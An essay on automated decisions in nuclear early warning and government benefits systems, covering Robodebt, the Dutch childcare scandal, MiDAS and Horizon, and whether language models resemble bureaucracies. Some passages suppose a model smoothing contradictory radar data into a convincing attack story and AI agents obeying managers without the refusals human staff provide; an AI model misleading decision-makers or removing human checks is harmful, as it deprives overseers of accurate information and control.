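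The result depends just as heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand. In a severe crisis, someone might reasonably put the chance of an attack in the next ten minutes at one in 10,000. The same single warning that meant a 1% chance of attack in calm times would then mean a 91% chance, even though the sensor hasn't changed. This supports Sagan's worry about false alarms in a crisis, since officers could then believe one even if they reasoned well.

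That starting estimate has to come from a judgment about politics, because radar can't supply it. The Soviet Union tried to automate part of it with a program called VRYAN, which assessed the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression. Its bias contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

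### Johnson's lawsuit

In the 1980s Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued the secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, asking a federal court to treat launch on warning as an unlawful delegation. He argued that the Constitution gives decisions about war to Congress and the president, and that a capability to launch on warning effectively handed those decisions to computers. If officials have only minutes and know only what the machines report, he reasoned, their approval is little more than a reflex. On his account, officials would keep formal authority over a launch, but the computers would have the real authority.

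The court dismissed the case as a political question, one for the elected branches rather than judges, and an appeals court agreed in 1988. Neither court ruled on whether the president's approval would be a real decision. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are some evidence against Johnson's argument, because each time people doubted the machines, looked for other evidence and held back. But none of those warnings reached Carter, so they show how duty officers behave but little about how a president would, which was Johnson's main concern. Brzezinski, who was about to call Carter, was ready to recommend retaliation until Odom's third call.

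### Retaliation that nobody can argue with

Some strategists see a possible advantage in removing people from the decision. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) starts from the problem that a nuclear-armed opponent may not believe a nuclear threat, because carrying it out would invite the threatening country's own destruction. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. An automated launch system could deter an opponent in the same way, because it would carry out the threat even if retaliation had become pointless, and no argument could stop it.

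To test this, Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to intervene. Some read a vague threat, some an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, and some an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system. Respondents found both explicit threats more credible than the vague one and were more willing to back down in response to them. All three studies gave at least some evidence that automation further increased the threat's credibility or effectiveness, though Schwartz and Horowitz call that evidence somewhat inconsistent.

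The experiments measure what people say about an imagined crisis, and the advantage comes with drawbacks. Compared with the vague threat, the automated one made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of disarmament. The public, though not the politicians, also thought automation was more likely to cause an accidental launch. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems and worry that a government might build one to coerce its neighbours. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, however, have argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand for defence, partly because newer weapons leave less time to respond.

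The commitment is also weaker than the analogy suggests. People design the system and turn it on, and they may be able to turn it off. If they can, an opponent can still try to persuade them to, and the threat is only as firm as their resolve. The commitment also deters only opponents who know the system exists. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and its existence became widely known only in the 1990s, so it can hardly have deterred anyone in this way. A language model would probably serve this purpose worse than a coded rule, since anyone able to send it a message could try to argue with it.

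### Human control in late 2026

In a non-binding statement in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar commitments, so Russia is the only one of the five major nuclear powers that has not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a workshop whose participants found no agreed account of what human control requires in practice.

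The joint statement covers the final decision, which people already controlled in the United States. But the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all began earlier in the process, in test software, a message link and a satellite's misreading of sunlight. The separate American pledge is broader, promising a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that even such pledges don't settle whether "the loop" includes the assessment of warning data. It describes a hypothetical system that is fully automated from the satellites to a confident recommendation. The leader who receives it is technically in the loop but has nothing else to base a decision on.

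The article also claims that an AI given all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 test for a real attack, because a realistic test supplies the same data as an attack. That would be true if the test scenario had replaced every sensor's readings, but other warning systems were still reporting no launches. An AI that read those systems directly might have noticed the conflict, so whether AI would have helped depends on where the false data entered.

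The United States already uses older, rule-based AI to combine data for early warning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Newer methods are arriving more slowly. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes a Pentagon plan, announced in September 2026, for technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence to find links analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to filter out false missile tracks by their speed, shape and altitude.

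Such software could make warnings more trustworthy. In the worked example, cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise the chance that a single warning is genuine from 1% to 9%. But it is hard to know whether the improvement would hold in a crisis. Messmer points out that there is little data from nuclear crises to train such systems on, which makes them more likely to misread one.

Language models could affect a nuclear decision without being part of the command system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its launch decisions. He worries more about models that staff elsewhere use for intelligence or mission analysis. Their output could shape the advice that reaches a president, who might not know that a model had contributed. Shanahan wants officials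 to disclose any such use. US Strategic Command, which would carry out a launch order, told the Senate in March 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to people.

AI could give leaders more time by processing data sooner, but some participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that faster analysis would instead encourage faster decisions. A language model could also remove a clue that helped in June 1980, when the numbers on the displays made no sense together. If asked to summarise the same readings, a model might produce a coherent account of an attack, including a plausible reason why the radars had detected nothing. There is no public evidence that any nuclear command uses a language model this way.

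## What happened when governments put their rules into software?

A nuclear warning still goes to a person who can decide not to act on it, but much routine government work no longer includes such a person, because software applies the rule and sends the letter. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how this happened in two Dutch agencies, one for student grants and one for speeding fines.

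Officials in the grants department used to decide for themselves who was gifted and poor enough for a scholarship. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang to ask how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education, and girls could get less than boys on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes. Computers arrived in the 1960s, at first to store records and print decisions, but automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials only pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms they had formal authority but hardly any real authority. A new law in 1986 removed that approval step as well.

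Bovens and Zouridis call the original arrangement a street-level bureaucracy. They call the end point a system-level bureaucracy, in which no official looks at an individual case unless the citizen objects. Discretion moves to the system's designers, who decide what a vague word in the statute means, what counts as income and which databases to link. The designers of the student finance software, for example, coded the travel allowance in a way that a court later rejected. When a designer misreads a rule, the mistake affects every file of that type, not just some of them as it would with a clerk.

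Designers also decide what the software can take into account. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives an example in its chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* An American system for allocating home care asked whether the applicant had any foot problems. One assessor recorded none because the applicant was an amputee.

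Bovens and Zouridis saw benefits too. With software, a decision doesn't depend on whether an official looks out of the window and sees that the applicant came by car. Research in similar agencies had also found that decisions were legally sounder when they were made with the support of expert systems. Bovens and Zouridis limited their account to large offices that process thousands of similar cases under detailed laws. Australia's benefits agency was such an office.

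### How Robodebt created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so somebody who earns nothing for two weeks gets help for those two weeks. The tax office has employers' figures, but often only as a total for the year. For years the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through a service called Centrelink, treated a mismatch between those figures and its own records as a reason to investigate. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that the department found about 300,000 mismatches a year and that its staff investigated the 20,000 or so that seemed riskiest. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

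Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the department treated the tax figure as evidence of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. If the recipient didn't reply, or couldn't fill in the gaps, the system used an average:

assumed fortnightly income = employer's total ÷ number of fortnights in the period

For each fortnight on benefits, the system then calculated what the person should have received at that assumed income. It subtracted this amount from what the person had received, and added up the differences to get the debt.

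Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, earns nothing from January to June, reports this, and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. Under simplified rules, a claimant can earn A$200 a fortnight freely and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. The formula spreads her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 each. At that income she would have been entitled to only A$100 a fortnight, so the formula calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200. A 10% penalty brings the debt to A$5,720, although she owes nothing.

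In a similar case, Deanna Amato worked full-time for the first half of the 2011–12 tax year and then became a student. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), Centrelink sent eight letters to an old address, raised a debt of A$2,754 including the penalty, and took her whole tax refund before she knew about the debt. After she sued, Centrelink asked her former employer and bank for the actual figures, which showed that it had overpaid her by A$1.48.

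Averaging works if earnings are steady, and it can favour a claimant by moving income out of the fortnights in which they received benefits. But few claimants had steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert, analysed the records for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, and Austaxpolicy published his summary. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year.

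The department planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, up from 20,000 a year. According to the judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the result was at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. The judge also noted many documented deaths connected with the debts.

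### Who defended the software?

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, objected that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for cabinet said it wouldn't, and didn't mention averaging. The overview of the Royal Commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), says the proposal falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

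There was another warning in 2015, when only about 40% of recipients in pilots made contact. This meant that averaging was likely to be the usual method rather than a last resort. By late January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

By then newspapers were full of reports of false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was looking into the scheme. Officials gave his office a new in-house opinion that supported averaging, and explained away the 2014 advice with an account that the Commission found untrue. The Ombudsman's report (Glenn) accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had, and for the next two years ministers cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful. When the Ombudsman raised the legal question again, officials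 persuaded him to leave it out of his 2019 report.

Members of the benefit appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department corrected those claimants' debts but kept using averages for everyone else. It stopped in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt and shortly before the government conceded Amato's case.

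The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had acted dishonestly to hide its lack of a legal basis. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the Robodebt Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). One had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. According to Australian MP Kate Chaney's statement *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the other had misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the cabinet proposal.

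The software didn't need to be persuasive because determined officials defended it, twice persuading a watchdog to drop a sound objection. Anyone who thinks that a persuasive language model would create a new danger has to explain what the model's persuasiveness would add to that of human defenders.

The government has refunded or cancelled the debts. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, and that about 125,000 people had registered for it. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026, Services Australia says it expects fixed payments to go out by March 2027 and individually assessed ones to start in mid-2028. The budget package that began Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but The New Daily puts the scheme's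 cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### The Netherlands, Michigan and the Post Office

Dutch parents received an advance towards childcare and had to pay part of the cost themselves. Under the harsh rule at the centre of the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority could reclaim the entire benefit if parents couldn't account for all of their own share. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't document the last €300 of her share might owe the full €10,000. Officials had read this all-or-nothing rule into the law, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019.

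Software helped determine who faced this rule. From 2013 a risk model scored applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that staff got no explanation of why an application had scored highly. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 families were affected. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied for redress, and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

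Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its system, MiDAS, in October 2013. Like Robodebt, it averaged earnings, spreading an employer's quarterly figure evenly over the weeks of the quarter, and it treated the resulting mismatches as possible fraud. Claimants got a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and had about ten days to answer. If they didn't, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any staff reviewing the case. Those found guilty had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of four times its value.

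Michigan later reviewed the fraud findings of 2013 to 2015. It reversed about 85% of the roughly 40,000 that the software had made alone, and 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had taken some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the staff's effect. But staff involvement seems to have been a poor safeguard, since 44% of those findings were still wrong. The state refunded about $21 million, and in 2024 a court approved a separate $20 million settlement.

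Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in 1999, recorded the transactions of branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. Faults in the system could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office told sub-postmasters that their contracts made them liable for the shortfalls. It prosecuted about 700 of them itself, and courts convicted more than 900 people in all. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held most of that evidence.

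A High Court judge found in 2019 that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the convictions in England and Wales. The public inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. By June 2025 over 7,000 claimants had received more than £1 billion in total.

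### A bad rule, a reversed burden and misplaced trust

These cases combine three causes of harm, which need different remedies. The first is a wrong or unlawful rule, which can do harm without any software. From July 2015, before the online system existed, Australian staff applied Robodebt's method by hand to about 100,000 cases. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families no matter who selected their files. In the Horizon case, the fault was in the records rather than the rule.

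The second cause is a reversed burden of proof. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Post Office all required the accused person to disprove a figure, often without access to the evidence. Australian recipients had to find payslips up to about five years old, though Centrelink's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The reversal also explains much of the projected saving, because asking an employer for the real figures takes staff time and treating silence as an admission takes almost none. If Centrelink had still been required to ask the employer before raising a debt, it would have caught the bad formula in Amato's case.

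Misplaced trust in software did the most damage in the Horizon cases, where prosecutors and courts accepted a balance calculated by the software as proof of theft. In Australia, tribunal members did not trust the software's output, but the department ignored them.

Slowing these systems down would have reduced the number of victims but would not have corrected any false debt. Coded rules therefore already produce failures that pass the first part of the test for a difference in kind. If a language model misapplies a benefits rule and the office makes claimants prove it wrong, that is the same failure. To pose a new kind of risk, language models would have to cause harm beyond what coded rules already cause.

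### Do officials trust a machine more than a colleague?

Trust is the cause most likely to change when software can produce arguments for its recommendations, so it helps to know how much officials defer to software that can't. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants decided whether a school should renew a teacher's contract. They saw a prediction of the teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. If people are especially inclined to trust machines, participants should have followed the algorithm more often than the expert.

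Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the human expert's, either in the first study, with 605 participants, or in the second, with 904. The second study also varied whether the teacher's name suggested a Dutch or a minority background. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's group, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. This effect was about as strong with the human expert as with the algorithm.

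A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no extra deference to the algorithm, but no selective adherence either. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, though the experiment can't rule out that civil servants differ from the earlier participants.

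Later experiments with other groups also had mixed results. Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers were more likely to trust and follow the advice when it matched their own judgement. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

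None of these experiments reproduces a working office, where a clerk might have a heavy caseload, a deadline and a manager who tracks output. They also tested single decisions rather than months of routine, so they may miss the gradual slide that Skip Daly feared in Nevada. Still, they are evidence against the idea that officials obey a computer simply because it is a computer. If a score presented without an explanation mainly persuades people who already partly agree with it, a machine that could persuade officials who disagreed would have an effect that these studies did not find.

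### The case for formulas

The scandals are a biased sample, because governments don't hold public inquiries into formulas that work. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case for formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He collected about twenty studies that compared experts with simple statistical rules at predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would do well. The rules did at least as well as the experts in all but one study. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies in 2000. The formula was clearly better in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts were clearly better in 8.

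One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while people are swayed by mood, fatigue and whichever detail catches their eye. Meehl did allow for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday as usual, someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should overrule it. But Meehl and his colleagues later argued that people think they have found such exceptions far too often.

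In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese describes the legal scholar Aziz Huq's argument against a right to have a human decide one's case. Huq argues that human officials are also opaque and biased, and often give no reasons. An applicant may prefer a machine to a powerful stranger who might dislike them. Huq says that if a tool is flawed, the government owes people a better machine decision, "rather than a reliably unreliable human one". He accepts that machines may do worse in one-off cases and in basic choices about values.

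Robodebt is consistent with both Meehl's evidence and Huq's argument. Meehl's evidence concerns formulas that researchers had compared with real outcomes, but the department rolled out its averaging formula without properly evaluating its pilot. Checking a few hundred averaged debts against payslips would have exposed the formula's errors. By Huq's standard, Robodebt's machine decisions were unlawful and inaccurate, and claimants were entitled to better ones.

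Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make a stronger objection in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* They argue that comparing a machine with an individual is a mistake, because software in government usually replaces a bureaucracy. A bureaucracy may have rules about evidence, reasons and appeals because individual officials are unreliable. In Australia, the alternative to the formula was a compliance officer who had a file and the legal power to question employers. A formula might be more accurate than that officer's unaided guess but less accurate than the officer's decision after phoning the employer.

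Huq could answer that the old process reached only 20,000 people a year, and that human review on its own didn't protect the rest. The tribunal's members understood what was wrong with averaging, but each ruling corrected only the claim before them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended both a clear route to review for individuals and a body with the power to audit automated systems as a whole. An audit can find a fault that affects thousands of people, and an individual appeal can bring in a fact that the designers hadn't thought to ask about. Amato's lawsuit did both, but it depended on her finding a lawyer after she lost her tax refund.

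## Is a language model just a faster bureaucracy?

Some writers argue that a bureaucracy is already a kind of artificial intelligence, because it takes in more information than any one person could handle and produces decisions that no one person made. If they are right, people have lived with artificial decision-makers for centuries, and language models are only the latest kind.

Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, gives a detailed version of this argument. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues that a single mind can't price every sack of wheat or judge every claim for benefits, so people invented systems that can. Each system first reduces the world to standard inputs, such as market prices, entries on a form or digits in a computer. It then looks for patterns in those inputs, or checks whether a new case fits a known pattern, without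 any theory of why the pattern holds. Danzig uses astronomy to illustrate the difference between finding a pattern and explaining it. Johannes Kepler spent years trying to fit a shape to the planets' orbits before he arrived at the ellipse, and Isaac Newton explained decades later why it fitted. On Danzig's account, markets, junior officials and machine-learning systems all find patterns, as Kepler did, and leave the explaining to human thought.

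Many familiar complaints about AI follow from this. A system that receives only standard inputs is rigid, lacks common sense and misses whatever the inputs leave out, and its results are hard to trace through thousands of small calculations. Robodebt's formula used no machine learning, but it was also rigid, and it missed how irregular work varied over a year because it reduced the year to one average. The Australian staff who applied the formula by hand were rigid and missed this variation too.

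Danzig expects people to stop objecting to AI as unnatural, because they once objected to markets and government offices on the same grounds and rarely do now. He expects people's tolerance of opaque systems to depend on their role, since a driver doesn't need to know how a gearbox works but a safety inspector does. He expects failures to bring regulation, as the stock market crash of 1929 led to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. He also thinks supervising AI will resemble supervising junior officials, with probation, regular audits and wider powers only after good results, because a test before release can't show how a changing system will behave later. His most immediate worry is what governments and companies will do with AI.

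Danzig bases these predictions on the histories of markets and bureaucracies, choosing examples that seem useful without claiming that they are representative. The first prediction is also less comforting than it sounds, because people still fight over what markets do, as Danzig acknowledges, even if they have stopped calling markets artificial.

### Do narrow inputs still describe AI?

Danzig's paper came out in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT brought language models into general use. He knew that software could already write plausible essays, but most of his examples are systems that recognise faces, translate text or play board games.

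The travel data HMRC used had no place to record that a mother had come home through Dublin. She could explain this in a letter, though, and a language model could read it. In this respect a language model is closer to a clerk than to a form. It also partly addresses a complaint that Danzig ranked above opacity. He thought people resented automated telephone menus mainly because the menus couldn't understand them, and language models are much better at understanding unusual requests.

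But information still gets lost. The model has only what somebody gives it, so the mother has to realise that Dublin matters and say so. The office also usually wants only a decision to pay or not to pay. A form loses information at the start, and anyone can see that it has no box for land borders. When a model reads a three-page letter and returns "suspend", the details are lost after the letter has been collected, and the file still looks complete.

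Danzig's other claim, that these systems find patterns without grasping causes, has held up less well. He said only humans had insight into causes. Language models in 2026 propose explanations, write code to test them and change their approach when a test fails, which is hard to describe as only finding patterns.

### Libraries, markets and grain

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans make a comparison that fits language models better. They argue that a language model is a technology for using what other people have learned, like print or a library, rather than an intelligent agent. They add that it can also reorganise that knowledge, as markets and bureaucracies do. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing,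 through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Market prices work similarly, since a baker can learn enough about distant harvests from the price of flour without studying them.

Such summaries always leave something out, and the omissions can do damage. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks, which followed a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market before the 2008 financial crisis.

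This view is weakest where it denies that models are agents. An office can now connect a language model to its payment software and let it stop people's benefits, which libraries don't do. But bureaucracies also act, and we can say so without supposing that they have minds. The comparison with bureaucracies can therefore hold even if the comparison with libraries doesn't.

Farrell takes the argument further in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay describes markets, bureaucracies and AI as producers of "coarse-grainings", simplified pictures that keep some features of a situation and drop the rest. One of its examples is the nineteenth-century Chicago grain market, which sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers, then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to raise it to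 a better grade. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how, because the system looked purely technical.

Although anyone could read the grading rules, nobody can list the details that a language model drops as it processes a file. Farrell thinks this makes the losses harder to correct. Developers also train models to do well on average, which makes them less accurate in rare cases, and a model may give no sign that a case is rare. The essay cites Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who argue that an official uses a strange case to refine her understanding of the policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned.

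That comparison assumes an experienced official with some freedom, but HMRC's temporary staff had little experience or freedom. Written procedures involve the same trade-off between common and rare cases.

The essay is equally sceptical of people who want AI to replace bureaucracy. Officials often have to choose between aims that have no common measure. The US Work Projects Administration, for example, had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately, and no amount of computing can settle how to trade one for the other. Farrell tentatively bets that a bureaucracy full of language models will be harder to control than either its enthusiasts or its critics expect.

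### Robots made of people

The political theorist David Runciman applies the comparison to whole states and companies. In *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (Lewis and Runciman, 2023), he discusses his book *The Handover*, which takes up Thomas Hobbes's 1651 comparison of the state to an automaton. Hobbes wanted a machine built out of people that would make decisions without their passions. Runciman thinks states and corporations became such machines, which outlive the people in them and can carry out decisions that no individual could. He holds them responsible for much of modern prosperity and for the worst wars in history. He argues that if AI or nuclear weapons ever destroy us, it will be because we lost control of these older machines. But he also calls corporations and states "both like and unlike AIs", as quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *The Handover*.

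In the interview, Runciman discussed the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, a few days earlier. He compared it to being fired by ChatGPT, because the company's unusual structure had produced a result that hardly anyone outside could explain. But most of the staff threatened to leave, and the company couldn't carry on without them, so Altman was back within a week.

Donohoe (2023), reviewing the book as a serving Irish minister, objects that states and corporations have no life of their own apart from voters and shareholders. This is true of formal authority, but Aghion and Tirole's example of shareholders shows that formal authority may bring little control. The OpenAI case suggests a better version of the objection, which is that orders in a bureaucracy pass through people who can refuse, stall or resign. The Knight essay quotes Dean Ball, who later drafted the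 Trump administration's AI Action Plan, looking forward to managers who say "jump" and thousands or millions of AI agents that ask how high. If such agents replaced those people, Hobbes's machine would lose one of the checks that have kept it under control.

### Can a model have the standing of a procedure?

The comparison with bureaucracy also bears on who takes the blame. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reject two common answers. The first is that AI is simply a tool and its user is responsible. They think this fits a single-purpose system directed by an operator, but not a general-purpose model that carries out a chain of steps by itself. The second is that the AI is responsible. A bureaucracy controls its officials partly through their fear of losing things such as their rank or liberty. Developers can give software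 an aversion to punishment, but anyone with access can delete it, so punishing the software would achieve nothing.

Schmitz and Bryson propose that AI should have the same moral status as hierarchy and documented procedure. A procedure changes what officials can do and how responsibility spreads among them, but it never bears responsibility. An official can cite a procedure or a model's output as a reason for a decision, but remains answerable for the result. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement an "ethics sink" if responsibility disappears because people treat the system as the one who decided. They regard ethics sinks as the result of bad design and set three conditions for avoiding them. Named people must remain accountable, staff must be able to verify that the system works correctly, and an office should use AI only where it doesn't weaken the office's legitimacy or its ability to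 keep government stable over the long term.

Robodebt supports the first part of this claim. The Royal Commission blamed officials and ministers rather than the formula. The case also shows that an office can lose track of who is responsible even without AI.

The condition about verification is harder to meet. Schmitz and Bryson argue that people can check a model's output without understanding its internal workings, and give the example of a system that marks where two documents disagree. A reader can quickly confirm that each marked point is a real disagreement. But to find out whether the system missed one, the reader has to read both documents in full, which is the work the system was supposed to save. The gaps in Nevada's test rulings were omissions of this kind.

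A model is also easier to change than a procedure. Schmitz and Bryson note that people can alter digital systems almost instantly. A department that rewrites a procedure usually has to circulate it and retrain staff, and somebody may object along the way. A supplier could change a model overnight for every office that uses it.

### What an office might lose

Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors at Boston University, respond to the whole comparison in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025). They argue that AI wears away the expertise, deliberation and human ties that institutions depend on. In direct reply to Schmitz and Bryson, they say that good safeguards exist on paper, but people under pressure to save money or finish quickly will weaken them, and it would take superhuman willpower to keep resisting that pressure.

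Their argument about expertise is the most concrete. When a model handles a case correctly, a junior official misses the chance to learn from it, so over time fewer people know how to find and repair the model's mistakes. A shortage of experienced staff had already hurt HMRC's rollout. An office that gives all such checks to a model may save money for years before discovering that no one left can do them.

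Hartzog and Silbey argue that automation removes the moments when people stop to reflect or disagree. They cite Stanislav Petrov as a dissenter whom AI couldn't replace, because an AI risks nothing by objecting and its objections carry no weight. They say he refused to alert his superiors, but he seems to have told them that the missile alarm was false. That supports their argument better, because his superiors had given him the job of judging the alarm. A language model could list the same reasons for doubt, but they would matter only if somebody had to consider them.

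The evidence cited for the loss of human ties is a survey about "workslop", AI-generated work that makes more work for whoever receives it. About half of the recipients thought the colleague who sent it was less capable and less reliable as a result. This is evidence that bad work irritates people, but not much evidence about whether institutions will collapse.

In a reply he disclosed drafting with help from the language model Claude, the law dean Andrew Perlman argues that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with how institutions should work, when they should compare it with how institutions do work. He points out that someone who can't afford a lawyer is choosing between imperfect help from an AI and no help at all. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for Jotwell in 2026, thinks this partly misses the point, because Hartzog and Silbey care about what holds an institution together as well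 as what it delivers. But he adds that people had stopped respecting institutional roles and rules well before AI arrived, and he thinks AI is making that existing problem worse.

The Dutch student grants office supports his point, since its officials lost first their knowledge of the students and then their discretion to ordinary software. The loss of expertise that Hartzog and Silbey warn about is therefore real, but coded rules had already started it. Language models could extend it to work that coded rules could never do.

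### Was the old kind of delegation contestable?

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno see the difference in the terms of delegation. They argue that when people delegate to a doctor, lawyer or adviser, they hand over only part of the decision, they can contest the result, and somebody is accountable for it. Delegation to a language model may lack all of this. The model supplies an answer instead of a range of considered options, its reasoning is opaque, and no professional is liable for the answer.

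Real bureaucracies often fail the same tests. In theory, Horizon's sub-postmasters and Robodebt's claimants could contest their debts, but often they lacked the evidence they needed or could do so only after they had lost money. Accountability was also slow, with the corruption findings over Robodebt coming more than ten years after the scheme began.

Institutions sometimes spread responsibility on purpose. Schmitz and Bryson describe a "public service bargain" in which officials give up much of their personal discretion and in return take little blame for decisions that follow the rules. Weber's ideal official carries out an order as if he agreed with it. Citizens may therefore struggle to hold anyone personally accountable for a lawful but harmful decision.

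Rulings under Nevada's arrangement are fairly contestable, at least in principle, even though a language model writes them, because the referee and the courts can still reject them. Whether a decision is contestable seems to depend more on the rights and duties around it than on what made it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's contrast fits best where those rights and duties are missing, as when someone asks a chatbot about a symptom and doesn't see a doctor. A patient can complain to a medical regulator about a doctor's advice, but there is usually no equivalent for a chatbot's.

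Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that the person in the loop must have enough time to contest the output, a condition that applies to any delegate.

### When is speed a difference in kind?

A faster system can make more wrong decisions before anyone finds a fault. Suppose a fault spoils 4% of an office's decisions and an audit takes 20 working days to detect it. By then, clerks who make 500 decisions a day will have made 400 wrong ones (500 × 20 × 0.04), and software that makes 50,000 a day will have made 40,000. The audit works equally well on both, because a random sample of 1,000 cases will estimate the error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points whether the office has decided ten thousand cases or a million. The harm from the software is a hundred times greater, but the office can reduce it in familiar ways, with a smaller pilot, a daily limit or a quicker audit.

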